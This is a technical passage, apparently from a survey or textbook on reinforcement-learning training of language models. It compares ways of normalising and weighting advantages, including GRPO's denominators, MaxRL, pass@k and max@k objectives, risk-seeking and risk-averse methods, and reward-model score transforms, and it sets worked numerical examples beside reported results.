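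Normalising graded rewards is most justified when the scores are accurate but span a narrow range on some prompts. If a simulator measures a design's efficiency exactly, an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 on a hard problem may be a breakthrough. Without the division, that problem would have little influence compared with others whose scores run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues accept that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable, but say it hurts when they are noisy and close together.

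### Outcomes that depend on chance

Normalisation can also mislead a model when the measurement is accurate but the outcome is random. Bereket and Leskovec studied models that predict the probability of an event, such as a laboratory experiment succeeding. The model states a probability x, and its reward depends on what happens:

reward = log x if the event occurs, and log(1 − x) if it does not

If the event's true probability is p, the average reward is highest when x = p. A policy that maximises this reward should therefore give honest probabilities.

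GRPO scores every prediction in a group against the same observed outcome. Suppose the true probability is 80% and a group contains predictions of 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event occurs, the rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it does not, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The prediction of 90% usually scores slightly higher than the others, but it scores much lower when the event does not occur.

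The division shrinks that rare, large loss much more than it shrinks the common, small gain. It multiplies the centred rewards by 9.7 when the event occurs but only by 2.2 when it does not. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantages are:

| Prediction | Mean-centring only | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 90% | −0.021 | +0.70 |

With mean-centring only, the correct prediction has the highest advantage. With normalisation, the overconfident one does.

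The bias then feeds on itself. If a policy's predictions all lie close to x, the standard deviation when the event does not occur is larger than when it does by a factor of about x/(1 − x). The normalised update therefore favours the prediction whose odds are

true odds × odds of the current prediction

If an event's true probability is 80%, its true odds are 4. The update pushes a policy that already predicts 80% towards odds of 16, or 94%. Once the policy predicts 94%, the update pushes it towards odds of 64, or 98.5%, and so on. For any true probability other than 50%, the policy moves towards certainty in the more likely outcome.

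Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability, and trained a simple policy that could predict any whole percentage from 1 to 99. GRPO learned to predict 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The same method without the division gave accurate probabilities.

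They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on real biological data to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a given property of a cell. They took 4 rollouts per question and tested the model on genes not seen in training. They measured *calibration error* by sorting predictions into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The table also includes PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which uses the mean reward of the other rollouts as its baseline.

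| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because here it means only whether the prediction fell on the correct side of 50%, so someone who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the problem. GRPO was also worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, because it gave nearly all of them extreme probabilities. All four methods used ratio clipping on the gene data, so clipping did not cause the overconfidence.

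This is the strongest evidence against dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the theory predicts the failure, a controlled simulation reproduces it, and it also occurs in a language model on real data. The evidence applies to tasks in which all rollouts in a group share one random outcome. A large batch contains both kinds of outcome, so dividing by its standard deviation would scale both equally and should avoid most of the bias, but Bereket and Leskovec did not test this.

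### Group, batch or running window

Consider a group of 16 with one success. The success has a centred reward of 0.94, and its final advantage depends on where the standard deviation comes from:

| Denominator | Standard deviation | Advantage of the success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.94 |
| Group | 0.24 | 3.87 |
| Batch in which 50% of rollouts succeed | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| Batch in which 1% of rollouts succeed | 0.10 | 9.4 |

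Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's group gives a lone success in that group the same advantage regardless of the rewards on other prompts. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales the advantages on all prompts by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay as they were after mean-centring. This scaling acts like a learning rate that rises when rewards in the batch vary little and falls when they vary a lot.

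In the running example of A, B and C, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave a lone B and a lone C nearly the same advantage. Dividing instead by the standard deviation over a large batch, which is about 1.90, gives a lone B an advantage of 0.49 and a C in a group with fourteen As and one B an advantage of 9.3. On average, the update then pushes C about 2.9 times as strongly as B, the same ratio as with no division.

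This works only with a large batch. In a minibatch of 32 rollouts with three Bs and no C, the standard deviation is 0.29. Replacing one A with a C raises it to 3.3, which shrinks every other advantage in the minibatch by a factor of about 11. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that statistics from small minibatches are noisy, and suggests this as one reason PPO tends to train more stably with large batches.

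Implementations also differ in whether they compute the batch's standard deviation from the raw rewards or from centred rewards, which have each group's mean subtracted. If half the prompts always succeed and half always fail, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the raw rewards and zero for the centred ones. If 90% of groups have identical rewards and the other 10% each have one success in 16 samples, the centred rewards have a standard deviation of 0.077. Each success then gets an advantage of 12.2, about three times the maximum possible when dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Dropping the groups with identical rewards before computing the standard deviation reduces that advantage to 3.87.

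Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, give two reasons for normalising over the whole batch. A large batch has a nearly constant standard deviation, so dividing by it barely biases the gradient. They also argue that normalising with statistics from a single prompt encourages a model to overfit easy prompts and exploit flaws in the reward.

One of their experiments compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ by training a 7-billion-parameter model on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but solved almost none from the next year's competition, even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ reached only 71% on the training problems but solved 40% of the new ones within 16 attempts. The GRPO model's answers averaged 30 tokens, against 425 for REINFORCE++, which suggests that the GRPO model had memorised the training answers.

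However, the basic version of REINFORCE++ also takes one answer per prompt, subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean and computes the KL penalty differently. The variant REINFORCE++-Baseline tests the denominator more directly, because it subtracts the group mean as GRPO does but divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a separate experiment with a reward model, this variant scored 44.2 on a chat benchmark, against 46.8 for GRPO. On mathematics and programming tests outside the training data, it averaged 83.1, against 83.5 for GRPO. The basic version averaged 85.5, so its advantage on these tests probably came from something other than the denominator.

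Liu and colleagues tested the denominator more directly by subtracting the group mean in every run and dividing by the standard deviation of either the group or the batch. Dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better with both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter base models. They think it does so because it makes the gradients smaller, which prevents excessive updates. The ScaleRL study later found the same combination of group mean and batch standard deviation marginally better.

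The difference can be larger when success is rare. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve problems with much shorter reasoning. It cut off answers at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which left many groups with one or two successes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages in any mixed group of 16 add up to 16, however few successes it has. Dividing by a batch standard deviation of 0.5 instead gives a group with one success a total of only 3.75.

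In the paper's comparison, the largest advantage was 3.75 when normalised by the group's standard deviation and 1.88 when normalised by the batch's. The paper argues that the larger advantages change token probabilities so fast that ratio clipping removes much of the update, wasting the signal that normalisation was meant to amplify. The group version's reward dropped sharply near step 280, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell below 5% during training, while the batch version's accuracy stayed above 10%. Both figures are far below the 61% and 80% that the two starting models score in the paper's main evaluation, so the experiment is better evidence about stability than about final performance.

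A *running window*, used by Muesli, the Atari method described earlier, averages the standard deviation over recent batches. A slow window hardly reacts to the current batch, so a rare success has little effect on its own denominator. Suppose the window has contained only As and Bs so far, and gives each new group 1% weight. The first C, in a group with fourteen As and one B, then gets an advantage of about 33, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. Of the three denominators, this one reinforces a rare discovery most strongly. Such large advantages could also destabilise training, and Muesli limits them by clipping. The language-model comparisons in this section did not include a running window, so the support for using one comes from arithmetic and from results in games.

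### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

With fixed rewards and an unlimited model, the denominator usually changes how fast the model learns and in what order, but not which behaviour is best. This no longer holds if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as with Li and colleagues' diversity rewards, where an answer earns less when others resemble it. As one kind of answer becomes common, its reward falls, and training settles on a mixture where the updates favouring each kind balance. The denominator changes how strongly each group affects the updates, so it changes that mixture.

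Suppose a policy can give two kinds of answer, X with quality 1 and Y with a lower quality. An answer's reward is its quality times the share of the other rollouts that are of the other kind. With groups of 4 and a Y quality of 0.5, the possible mixed groups are:

| Group | Reward of each X | Reward of each Y | Advantage of each X, centred | Advantage of each X, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
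| One X, three Ys | 1 | 0.17 | +0.625 | +1.73 |
| Two Xs, two Ys | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.167 | +1 |
| Three Xs, one Y | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.042 | −0.58 |

Normalisation keeps only which kind is ahead in each group and discards by how much. In a group with three Xs, Y is only slightly ahead, but the normalised penalty on X is as strong as if Y had won by a wide margin. Solving for the probability at which the average push on X is zero gives:

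| Quality of Y | Final share of X, mean-centring only | Final share of X, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 69% |

With mean-centring only, a better Y gets a larger share of the final policy. With normalisation, X's share is 69% whenever Y's quality is between one-third and 1, because the same kind wins in each type of group. More training would not change this, but larger groups would, because both methods approach the same mixture as the group grows. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would also avoid most of the problem, because every group would be divided by nearly the same number.

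The results fit this account. When Li and colleagues removed the division, the number of distinct answers rose by 0.20 with the quality reward, by 0.80 with the reward for new word sequences and by 2.14 with the reward for differences in meaning. Only the last two rewards depend on the rest of the group. The untrained model scored 5.28. With the reward for differences in meaning, training with the division removed over a third of that variety, while training without it preserved all of it. Part of the gain may come from amplifying noise less, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

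### Choosing a denominator

In the table, the group mean is the baseline throughout.

| Kind of reward | Denominator to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, right or wrong | Large batch | Small gains in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and Liu and colleagues; no significant difference in *Magistral* |
| Right or wrong, with nearly every answer correct | None | Learning curves on easy data from Liu and colleagues, who used the batch mean as the baseline |
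| Right or wrong, with very few successes | Large batch, after dropping groups with identical rewards | One comparison by Bian and colleagues |
| Graded by a model | None | Tests with three rewards by Li and colleagues; a diagnostic run by Weng and colleagues |
| Dependent on a random outcome shared by the group | None | Theory, a simulation and a language-model experiment by Bereket and Leskovec |
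| Dependent on the other answers in the group | None | The arithmetic above; two diversity rewards tested by Li and colleagues |

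## Giving more weight to rare successes

Clipping, baselines and normalisation affect rare successes only as a by-product, but other methods deliberately give them more weight. These methods differ in what counts as rare: a success on a prompt that the model hardly ever solves, an unusually high score, or an unusual solution to a prompt that the model already solves another way.

### Dividing by the mean reward

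A classifier usually learns by maximising log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. With right-or-wrong rewards, an ordinary policy gradient maximises p itself. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose to maximise log p in reinforcement learning too. The two gradients differ by one factor:

∇log p = ∇p/p

The weight function is therefore 1/p, the same as for training only on correct samples.

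A training run doesn't know p, but it can estimate this gradient from successful rollouts. ∇p is the sum of π(a) × ∇log π(a) over all correct answers a. Dividing by p turns each π(a) into the probability of that answer given that the answer is correct, so ∇log p is the average of ∇log π(a) over successes alone. The method, MaxRL, adds up the gradients of the successful rollouts and divides by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of rollouts. It then subtracts the average gradient over the whole group to reduce noise. The resulting advantage is

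A_i = (r_i − group mean)/group mean

In code, this changes one line of GRPO: the denominator is the mean instead of the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the two methods give these advantages:

| Successes | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure | MaxRL, success | MaxRL, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +15 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.07 | −1 |

MaxRL gives a lone success about four times the advantage that GRPO gives it, and it drops GRPO's heavy penalty on a lone failure.

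The logarithm also has a link to repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The standard series for the logarithm is

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The gradient of the k-th term is the gradient of pass@k divided by k, so

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Plain REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Since the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p, stopping after T terms gives the weight

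w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

This weight is 1 when T is 1, approaches 1/p as T grows, and never exceeds T. Tajwar and colleagues proved that averaging over the successes in a group of G rollouts gives, on average, exactly the weight for T = G. Their practical version skips groups without a success entirely, so it doesn't subtract the average for those groups either. This removes the last term and makes T equal to G − 1. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, the weight is (1 − 0.99^15)/0.01, or about 14.

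| Pass rate | REINFORCE | GRPO, groups of 16 | MaxRL, groups of 16 | Exact log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 1,000 |

Changing the learning rate can offset any factor common to all rows, so the ratios between rows matter more than the values. MaxRL gives a prompt with a 1% pass rate seven times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, while GRPO gives it about twice the weight. If a single logit controls each prompt's pass rate, the update for the 1% prompt is 28% as large as the update for the 50% prompt under MaxRL, compared with 8% under GRPO.

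Larger groups make the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL. In MaxRL, they also raise T, which brings the objective closer to log p, while the REINFORCE objective stays the same.

### How MaxRL performed

Tajwar and colleagues first used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because they could compute the exact gradient of log p on it. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress when initial pass rates were low, even with many samples per image. MaxRL learned from similarly sparse successes and, with enough rollouts, closely matched training with the exact gradient.

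They then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve mazes. The training set had a million different mazes, so the model never needed to repeat one, and they varied the group size from 4 to 128 rollouts per maze. MaxRL with 4 rollouts beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, however many attempts the model had at test time. The RLOO and GRPO models gained almost nothing from extra attempts because their attempts on a given maze nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. This also left little for further training to reinforce.

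A third experiment trained a model with 360 million parameters on a small dataset, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly and was behind them at that point, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. With several attempts per problem, the RLOO and GRPO models became much worse than the starting model, while the MaxRL model stayed ahead of it for much of the run.

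The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 updates. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. During training, it also found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the prompts.

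Tajwar and colleagues calculate from the pass@k results that MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO at test time when the model generated several answers per problem. This assumes that a perfect verifier picks out the correct answer. A proof checker meets that condition, and a good set of program tests comes close. A user who has to choose between 100 unmarked answers may not get this gain.

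Maximum likelihood, which maximises log p, is an optimal way to estimate many kinds of model from data, but *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that this guarantee assumes a fixed source of data. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, which change with every update. This objection seems right, so the main support for the weight 1/p is experimental. *CurveRL* instead weights each prompt by how its pass rate ranks among those of the other prompts and by how many prompts have similar rates. Sun and colleagues report consistent improvements over GRPO.

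### Training for the best of k attempts

Developers can also train directly for pass@k, with one chosen k. The weight is then k(1 − p)^(k−1), which Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, explain as k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. The other attempts matter because a success adds nothing to pass@k if one of them also succeeds.

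The pass@8 weight is 7.5 at a pass rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. A prompt that the model solves half the time already has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so training for pass@8 gives it very little weight. MaxRL's weight never falls below 1, so it keeps improving the model's pass rate on such prompts.

For graded rewards, the equivalent objective is *max@k*, the expected best reward among k rollouts. *Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen et al., 2019) introduced an early related method, a risk-seeking policy gradient for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Because the user keeps only the best formula, the method learns only from the top few per cent of each batch and uses the score at the cut-off as the baseline. In the running example, where A, B and C earn 1, 2 and 20, a cut-off at the top 5% gives a baseline of 2, so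 C has an advantage of 18 while A and B have none.

Max@k gives a rollout credit for the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others, or zero if it doesn't beat them. As k grows, more of B's credit disappears, because another B or a C is more likely to be among the others:

| k | Expected push on C, relative to B |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary policy gradient) | 2.9 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 4.1 times |
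| 8 | 7.2 times |
| 16 | 57 times |

From k = 18, the expected push on B is negative.

This credit is never negative, which *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a flaw in a leading estimator by Walder and Karkhanis. The estimator's average gradient is correct, but advantages that are never negative act like a low baseline, which makes a policy repeat whatever it happens to sample.

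The usual remedy, subtracting the average credit of the other rollouts, biases the gradient here because those credits came from comparisons that may have included rollout i, so the baseline depends on rollout i's reward. Takashiro and colleagues instead recompute the other rollouts' credits without rollout i, then subtract their average from rollout i's credit. The result equals the expected best reward in sets of k that include rollout i, minus the expected best reward in sets of k that exclude it. These advantages always sum to zero within a group.

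For k = 2, the group of fourteen As, one B and one C gives:

| Rollout | Credit before centring | Advantage after centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.32 |
| B | +0.93 | −0.33 |
| C | +18.93 | +18.87 |

C's advantage hardly changes, but the update now pushes A and B down directly.

Takashiro and colleagues compared the centred and uncentred versions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training for the best of two attempts. On the Llama model, centring cut a proxy for gradient variance by 77%. It also raised pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, by 2.4% on the Llama model and 5.2% on the Qwen model. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

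The maximum reward among a few samples is noisy because it depends on one rollout. *OrderGrad*, by Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), generalises max@k to any weighting of the sorted rewards, such as the average of the best two out of four. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training with that average beat training with the best of four by 0.057 in pass@1 and 0.026 in pass@256, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model improved even at 256 attempts, although the average puts less emphasis on the single best rollout.

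### Exponential weights

Another way to favour high scores is to stretch rewards with an exponential instead of squashing them, which makes a policy seek risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise

(1/β) × log(average of exp(βr))

When β is close to zero, this is almost the mean reward, and as β grows it approaches the highest possible reward. A negative β moves it towards the lowest reward and makes the policy cautious. The advantage of rollout i is

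A_i = (1/β) × (exp(βr_i)/average of exp(βr) − 1)

With β = 0.2, the running example gives these values. They leave out the common factor 1/β = 5, which does not affect the comparison.

| Behaviour | exp(0.2r) | Divided by the mean, minus 1 | Expected push | Push without the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | −0.314 | −0.282 | −0.252 |
| B | 1.49 | −0.162 | −0.015 | +0.065 |
| C | 54.60 | +29.682 | +0.297 | +0.187 |

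B's reward is above the mean reward, but the exponential of its reward is below the mean exponential of 1.78, so the update now slightly lowers B's probability. As with a logarithm, the effect depends on the units of the reward, so β has to suit them.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the exponential transformation approximately recovers MaxRL. The average of exp(βr) is 1 + (e^β − 1)p, and its logarithm behaves like log p when β is large and p is not too close to zero. The transformation therefore also gives more weight to hard prompts.

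Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a bandit problem that has 100 actions. The best action has a reward of 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated on a different action with a reward of 0.6. The policy's reward stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more. They also proved that an ordinary policy gradient step can lower the probability of the best action, and that for any starting policy, a large enough β prevents this.

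Increasing β further eventually slows learning. Once the best action's exponential dominates the average, its ratio to that average cannot grow any more, while the factor 1/β keeps shrinking. The proofs assume the exact gradient, so they do not cover cases where the model never samples the best answer.

Jiang and colleagues put the exponential advantage into GRPO and trained five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They report that pass@k, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, improved consistently on six benchmarks, and that pass@1 stayed the same or improved.

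### A rare solution to a prompt the model can solve

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using a familiar method in 49% of attempts and an unfamiliar one in 1%. The success rate is 50%, so the prompt is not hard. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and the expected push on the logit of either one is

w(p) × π(a) × (1 − p)

The familiar method gets 49 times the push of the unfamiliar one under REINFORCE, GRPO, MaxRL and pass@k, because a weight that depends only on p multiplies both pushes equally. These methods can help the model solve new problems, but they cannot favour a new solution to a problem it already solves.

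F-GRPO, whose analysis of group size appeared earlier, addresses this situation only indirectly. Plyusov and colleagues multiply GRPO's advantage by a power of the failure rate, which *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) writes as (1 − p)^α in its comparison of weighting methods. With α = 1, the update on a prompt is half its usual size at a pass rate of 50% and a tenth at 90%. Training therefore slows down on prompts where a common solution is crowding out rare ones. The rare solutions survive longer, but the method never reinforces them more than the common one.

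Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that multiplying GRPO's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the pass rate, optimises arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The first term is half of GRPO's objective. The second is largest at a pass rate of 50%, so it acts as a small reward for leaving some probability on wrong answers.

To separate the two solutions, a method has to use the probability of each rollout. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) does this for formal theorem proving, where software checks every proof. It found that GRPO reinforces proofs that are already likely under the model and neglects rare correct ones. Its remedy ranks the rollouts in a group by probability and gives more probable correct proofs less reward. A rare correct proof then has a higher advantage than a common one, and pass@k improved over a wide range of k. Low probability is only a rough sign of a new idea, though,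 because a familiar proof in odd wording is also improbable. The diversity reward of Li and colleagues instead uses a classifier to compare what answers mean.

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, also uses probability, but applies it to the update instead of the reward. The *surprisal* of an action is −log π(a), which is large for unlikely actions. The method multiplies each term of the policy gradient by a gate:

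gate = σ(advantage × surprisal)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. An unlikely action with a positive advantage has a gate close to 1, an unlikely action with a negative advantage has a gate close to 0, and a very likely action has a gate of about ½. The reasoning is that a rare success is a discovery worth exploiting, while the policy already avoids a rare failure.

For any positive advantage, the gate lies between ½ and 1, so a rare success can gain at most a factor of two over a common one. In the example with two solutions and a baseline of 0.5, the gates are 0.59 for the familiar method and 0.91 for the unfamiliar one. This reduces the familiar method's lead from 49 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The gate affects failures much more strongly. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% has a gate of 0.09, so it barely affects the update.

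The gate favours hard prompts only mildly. With right-or-wrong rewards, no baseline, and all correct answers treated as one action, its weight is 1/(1 + p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.99 when p is 1% and 0.67 when p is 50%.

Osband tested the gate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by telling the network only whether its guess was right. The gate closed about half the gap between an ordinary policy gradient and training with the true labels. It still helped with 100 guesses per image, when little sampling noise remained, so part of the gain came from a better average direction. Osband also tested the gate on reversing token sequences and on 28 simulated control tasks. None of the tests involved fine-tuning a language model, where it would matter whether the gate applied to each token or to the whole answer. A whole answer of several hundred tokens has such a high surprisal that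 nearly every success would have a gate of almost 1, whether the solution was common or rare. Applying the gate to each token avoids this problem.

### Noise, mistakes and luck

The first drawback of favouring rare successes is noise. Gradient estimates for hard prompts are already unreliable because few groups contain a success. A higher weight gives these estimates a larger share of the batch gradient, though it doesn't make each one less reliable.

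Decugis and colleagues studied this trade-off by training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They found that concentrating on hard problems makes each update more informative but also more variable. Focusing on hard problems helped exploration early in training, but focusing on medium-difficulty problems worked better later. Their method, FADE, adjusts the weights as the policy's entropy and pass rates change. It reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. MaxRL's weights also change as pass rates rise, but they depend only on p.

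Grading mistakes cause more trouble on hard prompts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers. On a prompt that the model truly solves 0.1% of the time, ten out of eleven apparent successes are wrong, compared with only about 1% on a prompt it solves half the time. MaxRL gives the harder prompt about seven times the weight of the easier one. A policy can also learn to exploit such mistakes systematically, which a later section covers.

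Luck is a separate problem, because it arises even when every score is accurate. If one behaviour always earns 1 and another earns 10 on 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise, the second averages 0.5, half as much as the first. But the second is worth 1.43 under max@3 and as much as a certain reward of 1.39 under the exponential objective with β = 0.2, so it ranks higher under both objectives. It is the right choice for someone who runs the model three times and keeps the best result, but it halves the expected reward for someone who runs the model once.

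The same conflict appears in pass@1. Parmas et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base to maximise the average of the two best rollouts out of four, then out of six. Moving from four to six rollouts raised pass@256 but lowered pass@1. Jiang et al. and Tajwar et al. report no loss in pass@1 relative to GRPO. Their objectives still give some weight to prompts that the model often solves, whereas the pass@k objective gives those prompts almost none.

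### The argument for risk aversion

Like the papers on risk-seeking methods, *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO reinforces common answers and neglects rare, informative ones. It concludes, however, that training should be risk-averse and concentrate on the lowest scores.

One right-or-wrong reward has no low tail to speak of, so RiskPO combines one answer to each of several questions into a bundle and adds up the scores. It tracks two quantiles of the bundle scores, a lower one a and an upper one b. The advantage is zero for a bundle that scores b or more, and it becomes more negative as the score falls below b. Below a, it falls faster, by an amount that depends on a weight ω. For bundles of five questions with a = 2, b = 4 and ω = 1, the advantages are:

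| Correct answers in bundle | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

All answers in a bundle share the same advantage, so a lone correct answer gets −4. If that answer had been wrong too, the bundle would have got −6, so being correct gains it 2. In a bundle where the other four answers are all correct, a fifth correct answer gains nothing. A correct answer gains more when others in its bundle are wrong, which is how a risk-averse objective ends up emphasising difficult questions. A question that the model always gets wrong still affects the update, whereas it would have no effect under GRPO.

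The risk-seeking method of Jiang and colleagues differs from that of Ren and colleagues mostly in vocabulary, since both increase the influence of prompts with low pass rates. Jiang and colleagues compare answers to the same prompt and favour the best, while Ren and colleagues compare bundles of different questions and favour improvement in the worst.

The two approaches differ in the sign of their updates. RiskPO's advantages are never positive, so, like a policy gradient with a high baseline, it pushes the policy away from what it has just sampled. Ren and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that their risk-averse update slows the loss of *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. Decugis and colleagues also found that methods that emphasise failures keep entropy high and learn quickly at first. But later in training, rewards fell and answers became less diverse,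 because the updates changed the model's output weights in almost a single direction. They did not test RiskPO, but the result is a reason to run it for a long time before trusting its early gains.

### Different tasks and different measures

The studies are hard to set against each other because they measure different things:

| Study | Tasks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | Images, mazes, mathematics | pass@1 and pass@k |
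| Takashiro and colleagues | Mathematics | pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, gradient variance |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics | pass@k up to 1,024 attempts |
| Osband | Digits, token reversal, simulated control | Error and reward, with no repeated attempts |
| Ren and colleagues | Mathematics, images with text, programming | pass@1 and pass@k |
| Decugis and colleagues | Programming, with mathematics as a test of transfer | Steps to best pass@1, pass@100 |

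The language-model results in favour of rare successes come mostly from mathematics with automatic checking, where a high score nearly always means a correct final answer. They don't rebut the arguments about grading mistakes and luck, which apply to tasks with noisy graders or random outcomes. Takashiro and colleagues list noisy and partial rewards among the cases that still need testing, and MaxRL currently covers only right-or-wrong rewards.

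Pass@k with hundreds of attempts also has a weakness, which is that lucky guesses can raise the score. Answers in the AIME competition, which several of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 23% of sets of 256 attempts and 64% of sets of 1,024. Some of a gain at that scale may therefore come from more varied guesses instead of better reasoning. Formal proofs are much harder to guess, so guessing is less likely to explain the theorem-proving results in *Rewarding the Unlikely*.

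## Transforming reward-model scores in preference training

When software cannot check an answer, the reward often comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Its scores can take any value, so developers have to decide how much a very high score should count.

### What the scores measure

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, links them to scores:

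probability that people prefer y to z = σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of the predictions. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the scores therefore have no fixed zero. A score of 3 may be good on one prompt and poor on another.

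A difference in scores measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. A gap of 2.2 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. If nearly everyone prefers an answer with one spelling mistake removed, the gap is large although the improvement is small. Any increasing transform keeps the ranking of the answers, so the ranking is no reason to train on the raw scores instead of, say, their logarithms.

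### The optimum under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, a strictly increasing transform of fixed rewards does not change which behaviour is best. With a penalty, it changes the final policy. Training then maximises the average of f(r) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where f is the transform. Written out, this is the policy's average of

f(r(a)) − β × log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

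where π_ref(a) is the reference model's probability of behaviour a. Now define a second policy,

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(f(r(a))/β)/Z

where Z is the reference model's average of exp(f(r)/β), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for f(r(a)) and substituting the result turns the objective into β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the optimum.

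In the running example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and rewards of 1, 2 and 20. With β = 2, the optimal policies are:

| Transform | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Square root | 84.3% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| log(1 + r) | 86.3% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| Clip at 2 | 84.5% | 13.9% | 1.5% |

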